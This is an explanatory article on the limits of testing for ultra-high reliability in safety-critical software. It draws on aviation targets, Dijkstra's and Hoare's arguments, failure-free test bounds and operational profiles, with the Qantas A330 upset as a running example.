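# Why testing cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability: lessons from safety-critical software

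## What ultra-high reliability means and where the targets come from

In safety engineering, ultra-high reliability means failing no more than about once in tens of millions of hours of operation. Engineers ask for it where a single failure could kill many people, as in the computers that move an airliner's control surfaces or shut down a nuclear reactor. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set the threshold at one failure in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Civil aviation's best-known target, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is a hundred times stricter.

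Since the early 1970s, software reliability researchers have tried to measure how often programs fail. Their main finding about targets like these is that no feasible amount of testing can show that a complex program meets them, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Understanding this finding requires a few terms, and one real flight-control program illustrates most of them.

### A flight-control program that failed once

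On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the problem to how the program handled angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Three sensor units each supplied a value. If one of the two main values differed greatly from the others, the program used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This generally worked very well, but it failed when one unit sent several false spikes 1.2 seconds apart, as happened on that flight.

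The gap in the program's logic was a fault, a defect in a program or its specification. It dated from the system's development in 1991 and 1992, and peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests did not reveal it. The pitch-down was a failure, an event in which the system does something wrong in use because an input triggers a fault. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure, as this one apparently did for sixteen.

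The natural measure for a system that runs continuously is its failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour. The ATSB knew of only one such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, though one event may be too little data to estimate a rate. A reactor's shutdown system acts only when something else goes wrong, so engineers instead use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails when it is needed.

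Both measures depend on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system receives in real use. The sensor units had produced this kind of spike on only three known occasions in 128 million hours of operation, so the program failed rarely because it rarely received the input it could not handle. The same program would fail more often on an aircraft with sensors that produced such spikes more often. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the general point in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment.

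Counting failures also requires an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong. In the Qantas case, the ATSB reports that simulations after the accident showed the pitch-down commands were consistent with the system's operational logic, so the computers did what they were designed to do. An oracle that only compared outputs with the specification would presumably have passed the commands as correct. Butler and Finelli define software as correct or incorrect relative to its specification, and by that definition it is not obvious that the software failed at all. But the commands led to an accident, which is a good reason to count defects in the specification as faults.

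### How a fixed program can have a failure probability

Software does not wear out, and an ordinary control program always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. Its reliability still need not be 1 or 0, because it can be uncertain whether an input that makes it fail will arrive. For this reason, the chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects the conclusion some engineers draw from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard classes every software failure as "systematic" rather than random, and they infer that statistics does not apply to software.

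A companion chapter, *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, explains the idea with an urn. The urn holds one ball for each occasion on which the program meets some input in service, so common inputs have many balls and rare ones have few. A ball is white if the program handles that input correctly and black if it does not. The balls never change colour, but a random draw has a definite chance of being black, equal to the share of black balls in the urn. The colours represent the program, and the mix of balls represents the operational profile. The oracle is the person who reads the colour of each drawn ball, and if that person is blind and guesses, the tally is worthless.

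Butler and Finelli turn this into a formula. Let p be the chance that the program fails on any one input. The chance of at least one failure in n inputs is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A flight-control program reads its inputs at a steady pace, say K per hour, so after t hours n = Kt. Because p is tiny and n is large, the expression comes very close to

1 − e^(−Kpt),

which is the formula for a system with the constant failure rate Kp. At ten cycles a second, K is 36,000 per hour. To keep the failure rate at 10⁻⁹ per hour, p must therefore be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one wrong response in 36 trillion.

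The model depends on p staying the same from one input to the next, an assumption not everyone accepts. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program with a counter that overflows. It runs correctly 65,535 times and is certain to fail on the next run, so a tester who stopped just before then would have been very confident in the program, but mistaken. They also imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for about 35,000 hours without failing until 2020.

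Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples violate the conditions for using the model. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, lists those conditions. The program must start each run from a defined state, future inputs must follow the same distribution as those in the record, and somebody must detect every failure. A program that keeps memory between inputs can still be modeled this way, because one can treat the whole sequence of inputs since the last restart as a single large input. Suppose the flight computer restarts before each flight and its counter advances ten times a second. The counter overflows after an hour and 49 minutes, so only flights longer than that trigger the fault, and the chance of encountering it depends on what share of flights last that long.

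For a general-purpose operating system, the sequence of inputs from start-up to shut-down hardly ever repeats, and Ladkin thinks it close to infeasible to show that the repair's conditions hold. The two sides therefore seem to disagree less about the mathematics than about how many real programs meet its conditions. Assuming a constant p is favorable to testing anyway. Butler and Finelli note that if p changed with time, a tester would have to estimate it separately for each moment of the mission, which would take even more testing.

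### Why design faults are not like worn parts

Hardware engineers have long worked with very small failure rates, with some success. Their parts break, wear out or suffer damage from heat and radiation, and the engineers can measure how long the parts last. These causes seldom make two copies of a part fail at the same moment, so adding a spare greatly improves reliability.

A design fault is present in every copy from the first day, so a second computer running the same program on the same inputs will make the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers often use software for radically new systems, which gain little from the record of earlier designs, and that software has no equivalent of a safety margin. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that handles spikes one second apart and two seconds apart may still fail when they are 1.2 seconds apart,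 because a small change in its inputs can cause a large change in its outputs. Building the same functions in hardware does not help much, because a hardware design of the same complexity is about as likely to contain faults and as hard to check.

The two kinds of failure can also combine. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 suffered an upset in cruise that left 22 people with minor injuries. Daniels (2026) recounts in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that Airbus found a recent software release for one of the flight-control computers to be vulnerable to cosmic particles, which can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, also attributes the susceptibility to a software update. The investigation was still open in May 2026, so the cause of this upset was not settled. A particle strikes at random, like any other input that happens to trigger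 a fault, but the lack of protection against it is a design fault in every aircraft that carries the release.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The British Civil Aviation Authority worked out aviation's numerical target for Concorde and for the British airworthiness rules that followed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the history in an appendix to its advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

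1. In the 1960s the authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶.
2. It estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10 percent of those accidents. All such hazards together should therefore cause fewer than one accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷.
3. It assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred system-related catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

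A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the total loss of wheel braking. It counts as catastrophic if it would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

None of the three inputs is precise. The first is an order of magnitude, and the FAA itself describes the second as a rough estimate. The third was chosen for convenience, because analysing every hazard together to show that the total stayed below 10⁻⁷ had proved onerous and somewhat impractical. It is also the input most likely to be out of date. If an aircraft had 500 such conditions, each right at its limit, the total would be five times the intended allowance. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that the new circular accompanies, notes that systems such as fly-by-wire controls are much more integrated than they were when the agency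 set its safety criteria in 1970. The number has nonetheless not changed, and the FAA defends it on the ground that safety in service has been acceptable.

The agency also qualifies the figure in ways that people who quote it tend to leave out. The figure is an average over all the flying of an aircraft type, not an accident-rate goal, and a calculated value up to three times higher can still pass. With narrow exceptions, a single failure must not lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Meeting the figure is also not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. Regulators do not ask anyone to show by measurement that software achieves the figure.

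A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is still a sensible target. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life, this rate means a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure will occur. If each aircraft flies about nine hours a day, the fleet accumulates about 10⁸ hours. The expected number of failures is then 10⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.1, and the chance of one or more is 1 − e^(−0.1), or just under 10 percent. This covers only one failure condition; with a hundred, all at the limit, the same fleet should expect about ten catastrophes in its lifetime. Littlewood says in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that how much risk to accept is a decision for society and its regulators. The difficulty of checking a target does not show that it is too strict.

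### Targets in other industries

Aviation sets looser limits for less severe effects, and other industries have their own scales. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with one scale for functions that run continuously and another for those that act on demand. The levels apply to the whole function, including hardware, not just the software. For British nuclear plants, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives the figures for the protection systems of Sizewell B and of the then-proposed UK EPR, a later reactor design.

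| System or class | Failures per hour | Failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner, major failure condition | 10⁻⁵ or less | – |
| Airliner, hazardous failure condition | 10⁻⁷ or less | – |
| Airliner, catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ or less | – |
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
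| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Urban train, safety-critical processor | 10⁻¹² | – |
| Sizewell B, reactor protection | – | 10⁻⁷ |
| Proposed UK EPR, reactor protection | – | 10⁻⁹ |

The values in the two columns are not directly comparable. A protection system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ that is needed once a year will fail when needed about once in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. A pfd of 10⁻⁹ is therefore a far stricter requirement than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, unless demands come every hour.

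IEC 61508 does not allow claims of failure probabilities below 10⁻⁵ per demand or failure rates below 10⁻⁹ per hour, which are the lower ends of the SIL 4 bands. The Sizewell B figure is a hundred times lower than the per-demand limit, and the EPR figure is ten thousand times lower. Littlewood and Strigini found it discouraging that requirements had tightened in this way without matching progress in how to check them.

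### Three claims about a program

People discussing these targets often confuse three claims about a program: that it contains no faults, that it fails rarely enough, and that someone can show it fails rarely enough. A program with no faults will fail rarely enough if the hardware works correctly, but either of the first two claims can be true without anyone being able to show that the program fails rarely enough.

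The Qantas aircraft shows how the three claims differ. Its program contained a fault, so the first claim was false, whatever the reviews and tests of 1991 and 1992 had suggested. The second claim seems to have been true for this particular fault. The ATSB classed its effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic, and found that one occurrence in 28 million hours was within the range the certification rules allowed. But airlines accumulated those hours while carrying passengers. That evidence did not exist when regulators first certified these aircraft in 1992 and 1993, so nobody could have used it to support the third claim then.

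Unlike the other two, the third claim also comes in degrees. An assessor can be 60 percent or 99 percent confident that a program's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, although the pfd itself either is below that figure or is not. Littlewood and Strigini later thought they should have stressed this more in 1993. They also point out that the usual good practices for avoiding and removing bugs give evidence that a program is free of faults, but little direct evidence of how often it would fail if it had any. The limits of testing are limits on the third claim. A program may well satisfy the second, or even the first, even if nobody can show this before it enters service.

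## Dijkstra's claim that testing cannot show the absence of bugs

The best-known remark about the limits of testing is by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." It is the conclusion of a short argument, which supports the claim that testing alone cannot show that a program has no faults unless the possible inputs are few enough to try them all. The argument does not settle how far anyone can trust a tested program, though people often quote the remark as if it did.

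### From Rome to the *Notes on Structured Programming*

Dijkstra made the remark near Rome in October 1969, at a NATO conference on software engineering. *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970) records the discussion. Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who published rules for proving programs correct that same year, said it was easy to prove that both exhaustive testing and testing by sampling are futile. He thought tests could still supply the starting point of a proof. Dijkstra made his remark right after the American Alan Perlis replied that much of the complexity of programs was spurious and that a number of well-chosen test cases would be enough.

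Another participant, Lucas, then described an error in an IBM compiler that a proof had revealed. Neither the compiler's writers nor the product tests had found it. When someone asked how often such obscure errors turn up in practice, Lucas answered that nobody knows. Dijkstra's remark does not indicate their frequency either.

Dijkstra had written a fuller version of the remark in August 1969. It appears in *Structured programming*, his working paper for the conference, and in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), a longer manuscript that spread widely in photocopies. There he writes that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". He calls this a corollary, meaning that it follows directly from the argument before it, which people seldom quote.

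Dijkstra's distrust of tests predated this claim. In *What led to "Notes on Structured Programming"* (2001), he recalls that in 1957 two colleagues proposed letting external devices interrupt their next computer at any moment. This frightened him, because a program might then fail once and never again in the same way. He tried to show that the computer could always resume an interrupted program correctly, and found that under the proposed design it could not. It would fail only in very unlikely circumstances, which strengthened his belief that he had to rely on arguments rather than experiments.

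### The multiplier argument

Dijkstra's example in the *Notes* is a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. He asks how anyone could be convinced that it works correctly.

1. There are too many inputs to try. Each integer can take 2²⁷ values, so there are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would take more than 10,000 years.
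2. Any pair may be needed. The multiplier will meet only a negligible fraction of the pairs in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Its users therefore need it to be right about all of them.
3. Anyone who treats the multiplier as a black box, judging it only by its inputs and outputs, can do no more than test a sample.
4. Any feasible sample is also a negligible fraction of the pairs, and it may miss whole classes of critical cases.
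5. Black-box testing therefore cannot convincingly demonstrate that the multiplier is correct. The only hope is to use knowledge of its internal structure.

Dijkstra then applies the same reasoning to programs.

The figure of 10,000 years is out of date because hardware is now faster. A chip that multiplies a billion pairs a second would finish all 2⁵⁴ pairs in about seven months, and a thousand such chips would need about five hours. But every extra bit of input doubles the work. For two 64-bit integers, a common size today, the same thousand chips would need about 10¹⁹ years. Control programs take in far more than 128 bits. A flight computer that reads three 16-bit sensor values ten times a second receives 480 bits every second, and the fault in the Qantas aircraft appeared only when false values arrived more than a second apart.

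### Programs with many components

The *Notes* add a point about size. Suppose a program has N components, and each has probability p of being correct. The probability P that the whole program is correct is then something like

P = pᴺ.

With 1,000 components that are each 99.9 percent likely to be correct, the probability P that the whole program is correct is about 37 percent. If each component is only 99 percent likely to be correct, P falls to about 1 in 23,000. Dijkstra notes in his working paper that combining components into larger ones does not help, because two halves that are each correct with probability p^(N/2) still multiply to pᴺ.

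The formula treats the components as independent. If a team that gets one component right is also more likely to get the next one right, P will be somewhat higher. But large programs seem to contain many faults. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) cites crude estimates that professionally written programs reach customers with between one and ten errors per thousand lines. At that rate, a million-line program would contain 1,000 to 10,000 errors. This makes P practically zero, although P does not measure how often the program fails.

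### Cases in which tests can prove correctness

Taken literally, Dijkstra's sentence is false, because some functions have few enough inputs to test them all. A function of one 16-bit number has 65,536 possible inputs, which a computer can usually test in moments. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, adds that one can also restrict the claim that a function has no bugs to the inputs users care about. If they only care about dates within 10,000 years of today, a function that takes one date has about 7.3 million inputs to test.

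A test of every input proves correctness only if the tester has a reliable oracle and the function keeps no state between runs. Daniels and Tudor imagined a program whose counter overflows on its 65,536th run. If it had fewer than 65,536 possible inputs, it could pass a test of every input and still overflow later. The multiplier argument does not apply to functions with so few inputs, because its first premise is that there are too many to try.

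A finite set of tests can also complete a proof about infinitely many inputs, if the tester knows the program's structure. Geller's *Test Data as an Aid in Proving Program Correctness* starts with a program that sets y to 1 if x is greater than 0, and to 0 otherwise. Two tests, x = 1 and x = 0, are enough because the program's text shows that it treats every positive x like 1 and every other x like 0.

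Geller's harder example is a function F that calls itself. If x is 101 or more, F(x) is x − 10. Otherwise F(x) is F(F(x + 11)). The claim to prove is that F gives 91 for every whole number up to 101.

- **Tests:** Run the program on the eleven values from 91 to 101. It returns 91 each time.
- **Argument from the text:** For any smaller number, the program keeps adding 11 until it reaches one of those eleven values. It cannot jump over them, because there are eleven in a row. It then applies F repeatedly to the value it has reached. The first application gives 91, and since F(91) is also 91, so do all the others.

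For example, 50 leads to 61, 72, 83 and 94, so F(50) is F applied five times to 94, which gives 91. Hoare had suggested this kind of proof in Rome, with tests establishing the base cases of an induction.

Both proofs depend on someone reading the program. A different program that mishandled x = 7 but gave the right answers for 1 and 0 would also pass Geller's two tests. His examples therefore support Dijkstra's conclusion that black-box tests are not enough.

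Dijkstra himself had relied on exhaustive testing a year before the Rome conference. *The structure of the THE-multiprogramming system* (1968) describes an operating system that six people built part-time in Eindhoven. Its lowest layer shared the processor among programs, the next managed storage, and those above handled the operator's console and the other devices. The team tested each layer before adding the next, using test programs that forced the system into every relevant state.

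Dividing a system into layers reduces the number of tests needed. If each of four layers had 50 relevant states, testing them one at a time would take 200 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 50⁴, or 6.25 million. Dijkstra reports that the team found only trivial coding errors during testing, about one per 500 instructions. He promised that the finished system would be flawless, though testing was not yet complete when he wrote. But the team still had to decide which states were relevant. Dijkstra admits that it was hard to be sure they had overlooked none, and says they managed it only "as far as we are aware".

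As Wayne stresses, formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs, can show that a program conforms to its specification, but the specification may be wrong, as it seems to have been in the Qantas case.

### Absence of faults and rarity of failures

Dijkstra denied that tests can prove a program free of faults, but not that they can show failures to be infrequent. The multiplier example can illustrate the difference.

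Suppose users are equally likely to enter any pair of numbers, and a multiplier gives the wrong answer for one pair in a million. The chance that it would pass ten million random tests is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000. A tester who sees no errors in ten million tests therefore has good evidence that wrong answers are rarer than one in a million. Now suppose another multiplier is wrong about only one of the 2⁵⁴ pairs. Ten million random tests would have about a 1 in 1.8 billion chance of finding the error. Dijkstra would insist that this multiplier is incorrect, but hardly any user would ever notice the error.

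Dijkstra's second premise is only that any pair may be needed. The statistical tester can reach a conclusion by assuming instead that each pair has a certain probability of being needed, given by the operational profile. The conclusion therefore holds only for users whose inputs follow that profile.

Dijkstra's claim therefore does not settle whether testing can demonstrate a particular failure rate. It gives no reason to doubt that testing can support a modest target, such as one failure in a thousand demands. It also does not show that testing cannot demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, since a program can meet that rate and still contain faults. Showing that requires calculating how much a run of failure-free tests proves about the failure rate.

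### Hoare's question

By 1996 Hoare thought that experience had refuted a prediction that had seemed reasonable twenty years earlier, that unreliable components would severely limit the size of programs. Telephone exchanges were running continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. Hoare also cites MacKenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers, which found that software errors explained only ten or so. Very little software had ever undergone formal proof, so if testing cannot show the absence of bugs, why did software work so well? John D. Cook noted in *Software quality* (2018) that one could ask the same question again after another twenty years, with far larger systems.

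This is a strong objection to anyone who takes Dijkstra to mean that tested software is untrustworthy. Hoare answers in part that tests check the methods that produced a program more than the program itself. If a team plans severe tests in advance and its program passes all of them the first time, there is probably no systematic defect in how the team works. When a test fails, a good manager corrects the error and also looks for its cause in the production process. Tests can therefore support confidence about inputs that nobody tried, but only for someone who knows how the team wrote the program, so this is no longer black-box testing.

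Hoare also suggests that bugs are like two populations of mosquitoes, a vicious kind that bites immediately and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. People use even general-purpose programs in stereotyped ways, so early testers and customers soon find the vicious bugs, and the gentle ones remain. Hoare supposes that a typical remaining error would not recur for 5,000 years, and that a hundred new ones come to light each year. Crude extrapolation gives about half a million such errors in the code. Correcting each one as it appeared would take a thousand years to reduce the error rate by 20 percent, even if no correction introduced a new error.

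Hoare concedes Dijkstra's point with these numbers, since a program with half a million faults is far from fault-free. The numbers also show how far a satisfactory program can be from ultra-high reliability. One failure in 5,000 years is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so a program with only one such fault would meet Butler and Finelli's threshold of 10⁻⁷. Together, the faults cause a hundred failures a year, or one every 88 hours. Hoare's figures are hypothetical, and he calls the division into two kinds of bug a conjecture.

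Many systems tolerate failures at such rates because engineers design them to recover. Hoare describes how programs that search a system's memory for implausible records and reset them to safe values have lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. Telephone users do not notice the occasional lost record, but he says one could hardly recommend the method for air traffic control. The count of deaths does not show much about ultra-high reliability either, because it depends on how many programs could have killed anyone, and Hoare notes that not all the software on aircraft is safety-critical.

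He also gives proof more credit than his paper's title suggests. Research on proving programs correct helped establish practices that programmers now take for granted, such as building programs from simple nested blocks and having the compiler check data types. He recommends proof for errors that depend on rare coincidences of timing, which can stay hidden from tests for years and then cost millions.

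In *Retrospective* (2009), Hoare says his basic mistake was to set proof against testing, since the two support each other. But he adds that the software industry finally became interested in proof because of the arrival of hackers, who exploit flaws that no reasonable testing strategy could remove. The gentle bugs are harmless only as long as the inputs that trigger them are rare. An attacker deliberately looks for those inputs and can then use them repeatedly for as long as they work.

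## What a run of tests without failure proves

A program that fails often will probably fail at least once in a long run of realistic tests. A tester who sees no failures can therefore rule out high failure rates, and a longer run without failure can also rule out lower ones. Ruling out rates above one failure in a billion hours takes several billion hours of testing without a failure.

### The bound

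If a program fails each test with probability p, and the outcome of one test has no bearing on the next, it passes n tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a program's probability of failure on each test, p, is one in a thousand, it will pass 100 tests in a row about 90 percent of the time, so a tester learns very little from 100 passes. It will pass 4,603 in a row only 1 percent of the time. After that many tests without failure, the tester can state with 99 percent confidence that p is below one in a thousand.

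For other targets, let α be the risk that the tester will accept of passing a program whose failure probability is as high as p. There must be enough tests to make (1 − p)ⁿ no larger than α. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, this works out as

n ≈ ln(1/α) / p.

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so showing that a failure probability is below p takes about 3/p tests without failure. This is called the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the factor is about 4.6. The same factors apply to a system that runs continuously, with hours in place of tests, because a system with failure rate λ survives T hours with probability e^(−λT).

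| Target, per test or per hour | Failure-free tests or hours, 95% | Failure-free tests or hours, 99% | Years on one machine, 99%, if counted in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 5 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 53 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 525 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 5,250 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 52,500 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 525,000 |

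Raising the confidence level takes much less extra testing than setting a stricter reliability target. Going from 95 to 99 percent confidence takes about 50 percent more testing, and so does going from 99 to 99.9 percent. Making the target failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing.

The testing in the first row is feasible. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, report that the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B was tested with 5,000 simulated demands to support a pfd of 10⁻³. The figure in the last row appears in an annex to IEC 61508, in a table reproduced by Daniels and Tudor that gives 4.6 billion hours for a continuous function at SIL 4. Ladkin gives 460 million hours for the same level because he uses the looser end of the SIL 4 band, 10⁻⁸, while the annex uses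 the stricter end.

A failure-free run that is much too short proves almost nothing about a strict target. Suppose ten machines each run a flight-control program for a year, a total of about 88,000 hours, without a failure. A program with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times aviation's target, would get through that run 99 percent of the time. The tester can state with 99 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

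Here, 99 percent confidence means that a program right at the limit would fail the test 99 times in 100, not that this program has a 99 percent probability of meeting its target. To calculate that probability, the tester must also start with a belief about p, as in Bayesian methods.

### When a test fails

These figures assume a run with no failures. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculated how much testing is needed when failures occur. Supporting a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99 percent confidence takes 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one, 8,402 with two and 18,778 with nine. (Their method is Bayesian and treats every value of the pfd as equally likely at the start. The classical figures are each higher by exactly one.) The same proportions hold at stricter targets, so a single failure raises the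 requirement for 10⁻⁹ per hour from 4.6 to 6.6 billion hours.

In practice, a regulator is unlikely to license a reactor protection system with a known fault, even if the test results still support the required reliability. The developer repairs the fault and testing starts again. Giving the repaired program the same test as before ignores the earlier failure. A program with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ passes the original test one time in a hundred, so a developer who kept resubmitting it with useless repairs would need about a hundred attempts on average to pass.

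Littlewood and Wright instead count all the demands and all the failures since testing began. If the program fails on its 1,000th demand, it must then complete 5,635 more without failing. If it fails on the first, it needs 6,634 more, and if it fails on the last, only 2,033. They give no credit for the repair, since the fault may have contributed almost nothing to the pfd. But they also make no allowance for a repair that introduces a worse fault, and they admit that the rule is not cautious enough in this respect.

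### Butler and Finelli's life test

Engineers often test hardware by running many copies at once and waiting for some to fail. Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a life test would take for a system allowed at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. That is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than aviation's usual figure, and it implies an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures.

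If the testers run n copies, replace any that fail, and stop after r failures, the expected length of the test is

D = μr / n,

where μ is the average time to failure. The shortest possible test stops at the first failure, so r = 1. The middle column below gives Butler and Finelli's results, rounded. The right-hand column gives the failure-free run that would support the same target at 99 percent confidence, which is 4.6 times as long.

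| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure | Failure-free run for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 5.25 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 525,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 52,500 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 525 years |

A test that stops at the first failure is also poor at separating good systems from bad ones. If testers design it to wrongly reject a good system 5 percent of the time, it will accept a system ten times worse more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts the risk of accepting the worse system to about 1 percent, but the expected test then lasts 342 years, even with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

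### Faster tests and more machines

The obvious objection is that software, unlike hardware, can be copied for free and often run much faster than real time, so a billion hours of operation need not take a billion hours.

Butler and Finelli considered this. What the target fixes is the number of inputs, so the time depends on how quickly the testers can get through them. Let K be the number of inputs the system receives per hour in service, t the length of the mission in hours, P the permitted chance of failure per mission, and R the time it takes to test one input. The expected time to the first failure is then about

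D = RKt / P.

For the same target as before, and with a tenth of a second per test, they get the following.

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

If a system receives only one input a month, testers can run through a very long period of service in a couple of weeks. Multiplying by 4.6, for 99 percent confidence from a failure-free run, brings the last row to only 74 days. So testing can demonstrate ultra-high reliability for a slow system that is quick to test. Butler and Finelli did not think this helped much with the systems they cared about. A flight-control program reads its inputs ten times a second or more, and testers cannot change that rate. Slow systems also tend to do more work on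 each input, which makes R larger, and checking each answer often takes longer than producing it.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, and the objection is now a serious one for small programs. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes tests at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on a control algorithm already in service. One processor core ran and checked 320 tests a second. At that speed, the 4.6 million tests needed for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per test take four hours. The 4.6 billion needed for 10⁻⁹ would take 32 cores about five days. The number of tests is therefore no longer an obstacle for a small program that starts afresh with each input.

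Ashmore still thought real-time software was out of reach, because 4.6 million hours of testing, enough for only 10⁻⁶ per hour, was "stretching the bounds of plausibility". That assumes testing runs at the speed of the real system. If engineers built a simulator that flew an aircraft at a hundred times real speed and ran it on 10,000 machines, they would accumulate a million simulated hours every hour and reach 4.6 billion in a little over six months. This would be expensive, but some organisations have that much computing.

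Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies of a program in parallel for an hour each is not the same as running one copy for a million hours, since the one-hour runs give no reason to think the program will survive a second hour. They are right, but testers can deal with this if the system restarts regularly in service. The simulated flights must then have the same mix of lengths as real ones. They must also differ from one another, because running ten thousand copies of a deterministic program on the same recorded flight amounts to one test.

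Littlewood and Strigini conceded in 2011 that cheap, fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible since their first paper. They also rejected the hard limits, such as a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, that other writers had attributed to them. The reliability that testers can show depends on the system, which may be anything from a few lines of code with no operating system to a national air traffic control network. But they added that once the number of tests is no longer the main limit, other doubts matter more, including whether the oracle and the test harness are completely trustworthy. The harness is the equipment and software that feed the program its inputs and imitate its surroundings.

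The Qantas accident suggests how serious the second doubt is. The false sensor spikes behind it were so rare that engineers building a simulator in 1992 would have had no reason to include them. Their simulated aircraft might have flown 4.6 billion hours without this failure, and the formula would then have given a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The single pitch-down in real service gives a rough estimate about 36 times higher.

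A simulator used to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ must therefore include conditions that arise less than once in ten million hours, and include them about as often as they really occur. Engineers can imagine some of these conditions and add them. But however many hours they simulate, they have hardly any way to learn how frequent such conditions are, or which ones they have left out, until a large fleet has flown for years.

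### What the bound assumes

The formula is valid only under five conditions:

1. The tests follow the operational profile.
2. The outcome of each test is independent of the others.
3. The failure probability stays the same throughout.
4. The software in service is the software that passed the tests.
5. The oracle recognises every failure.

Under these conditions, the only remaining doubt comes from the limited number of tests, and it is easy to calculate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that a real assessor is never certain that the conditions hold. That uncertainty also lowers confidence, by an amount that is much harder to calculate and is usually estimated by expert judgement.

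An example from Bishop and Povyakalo shows how much the operational profile can matter. A protection system faces five kinds of demand and passes 3,000 tests, divided in the proportions that its designers expect in service. This supports a pfd of about 10⁻³ at 95 percent confidence. The rarest kind of demand makes up 0.2 percent of the total, so it receives only six tests. If its true share is 10.2 percent, the bound on the pfd rises to 4 × 10⁻², forty times worse, because six passes cannot exclude a program that fails on 39 percent of such demands. Another 300 tests of that one kind would bring the bound down to about 2.2 × 10⁻³. Relatively few extra tests of rare demands can therefore guard against an error in the profile, at least for demands that somebody has thought of.

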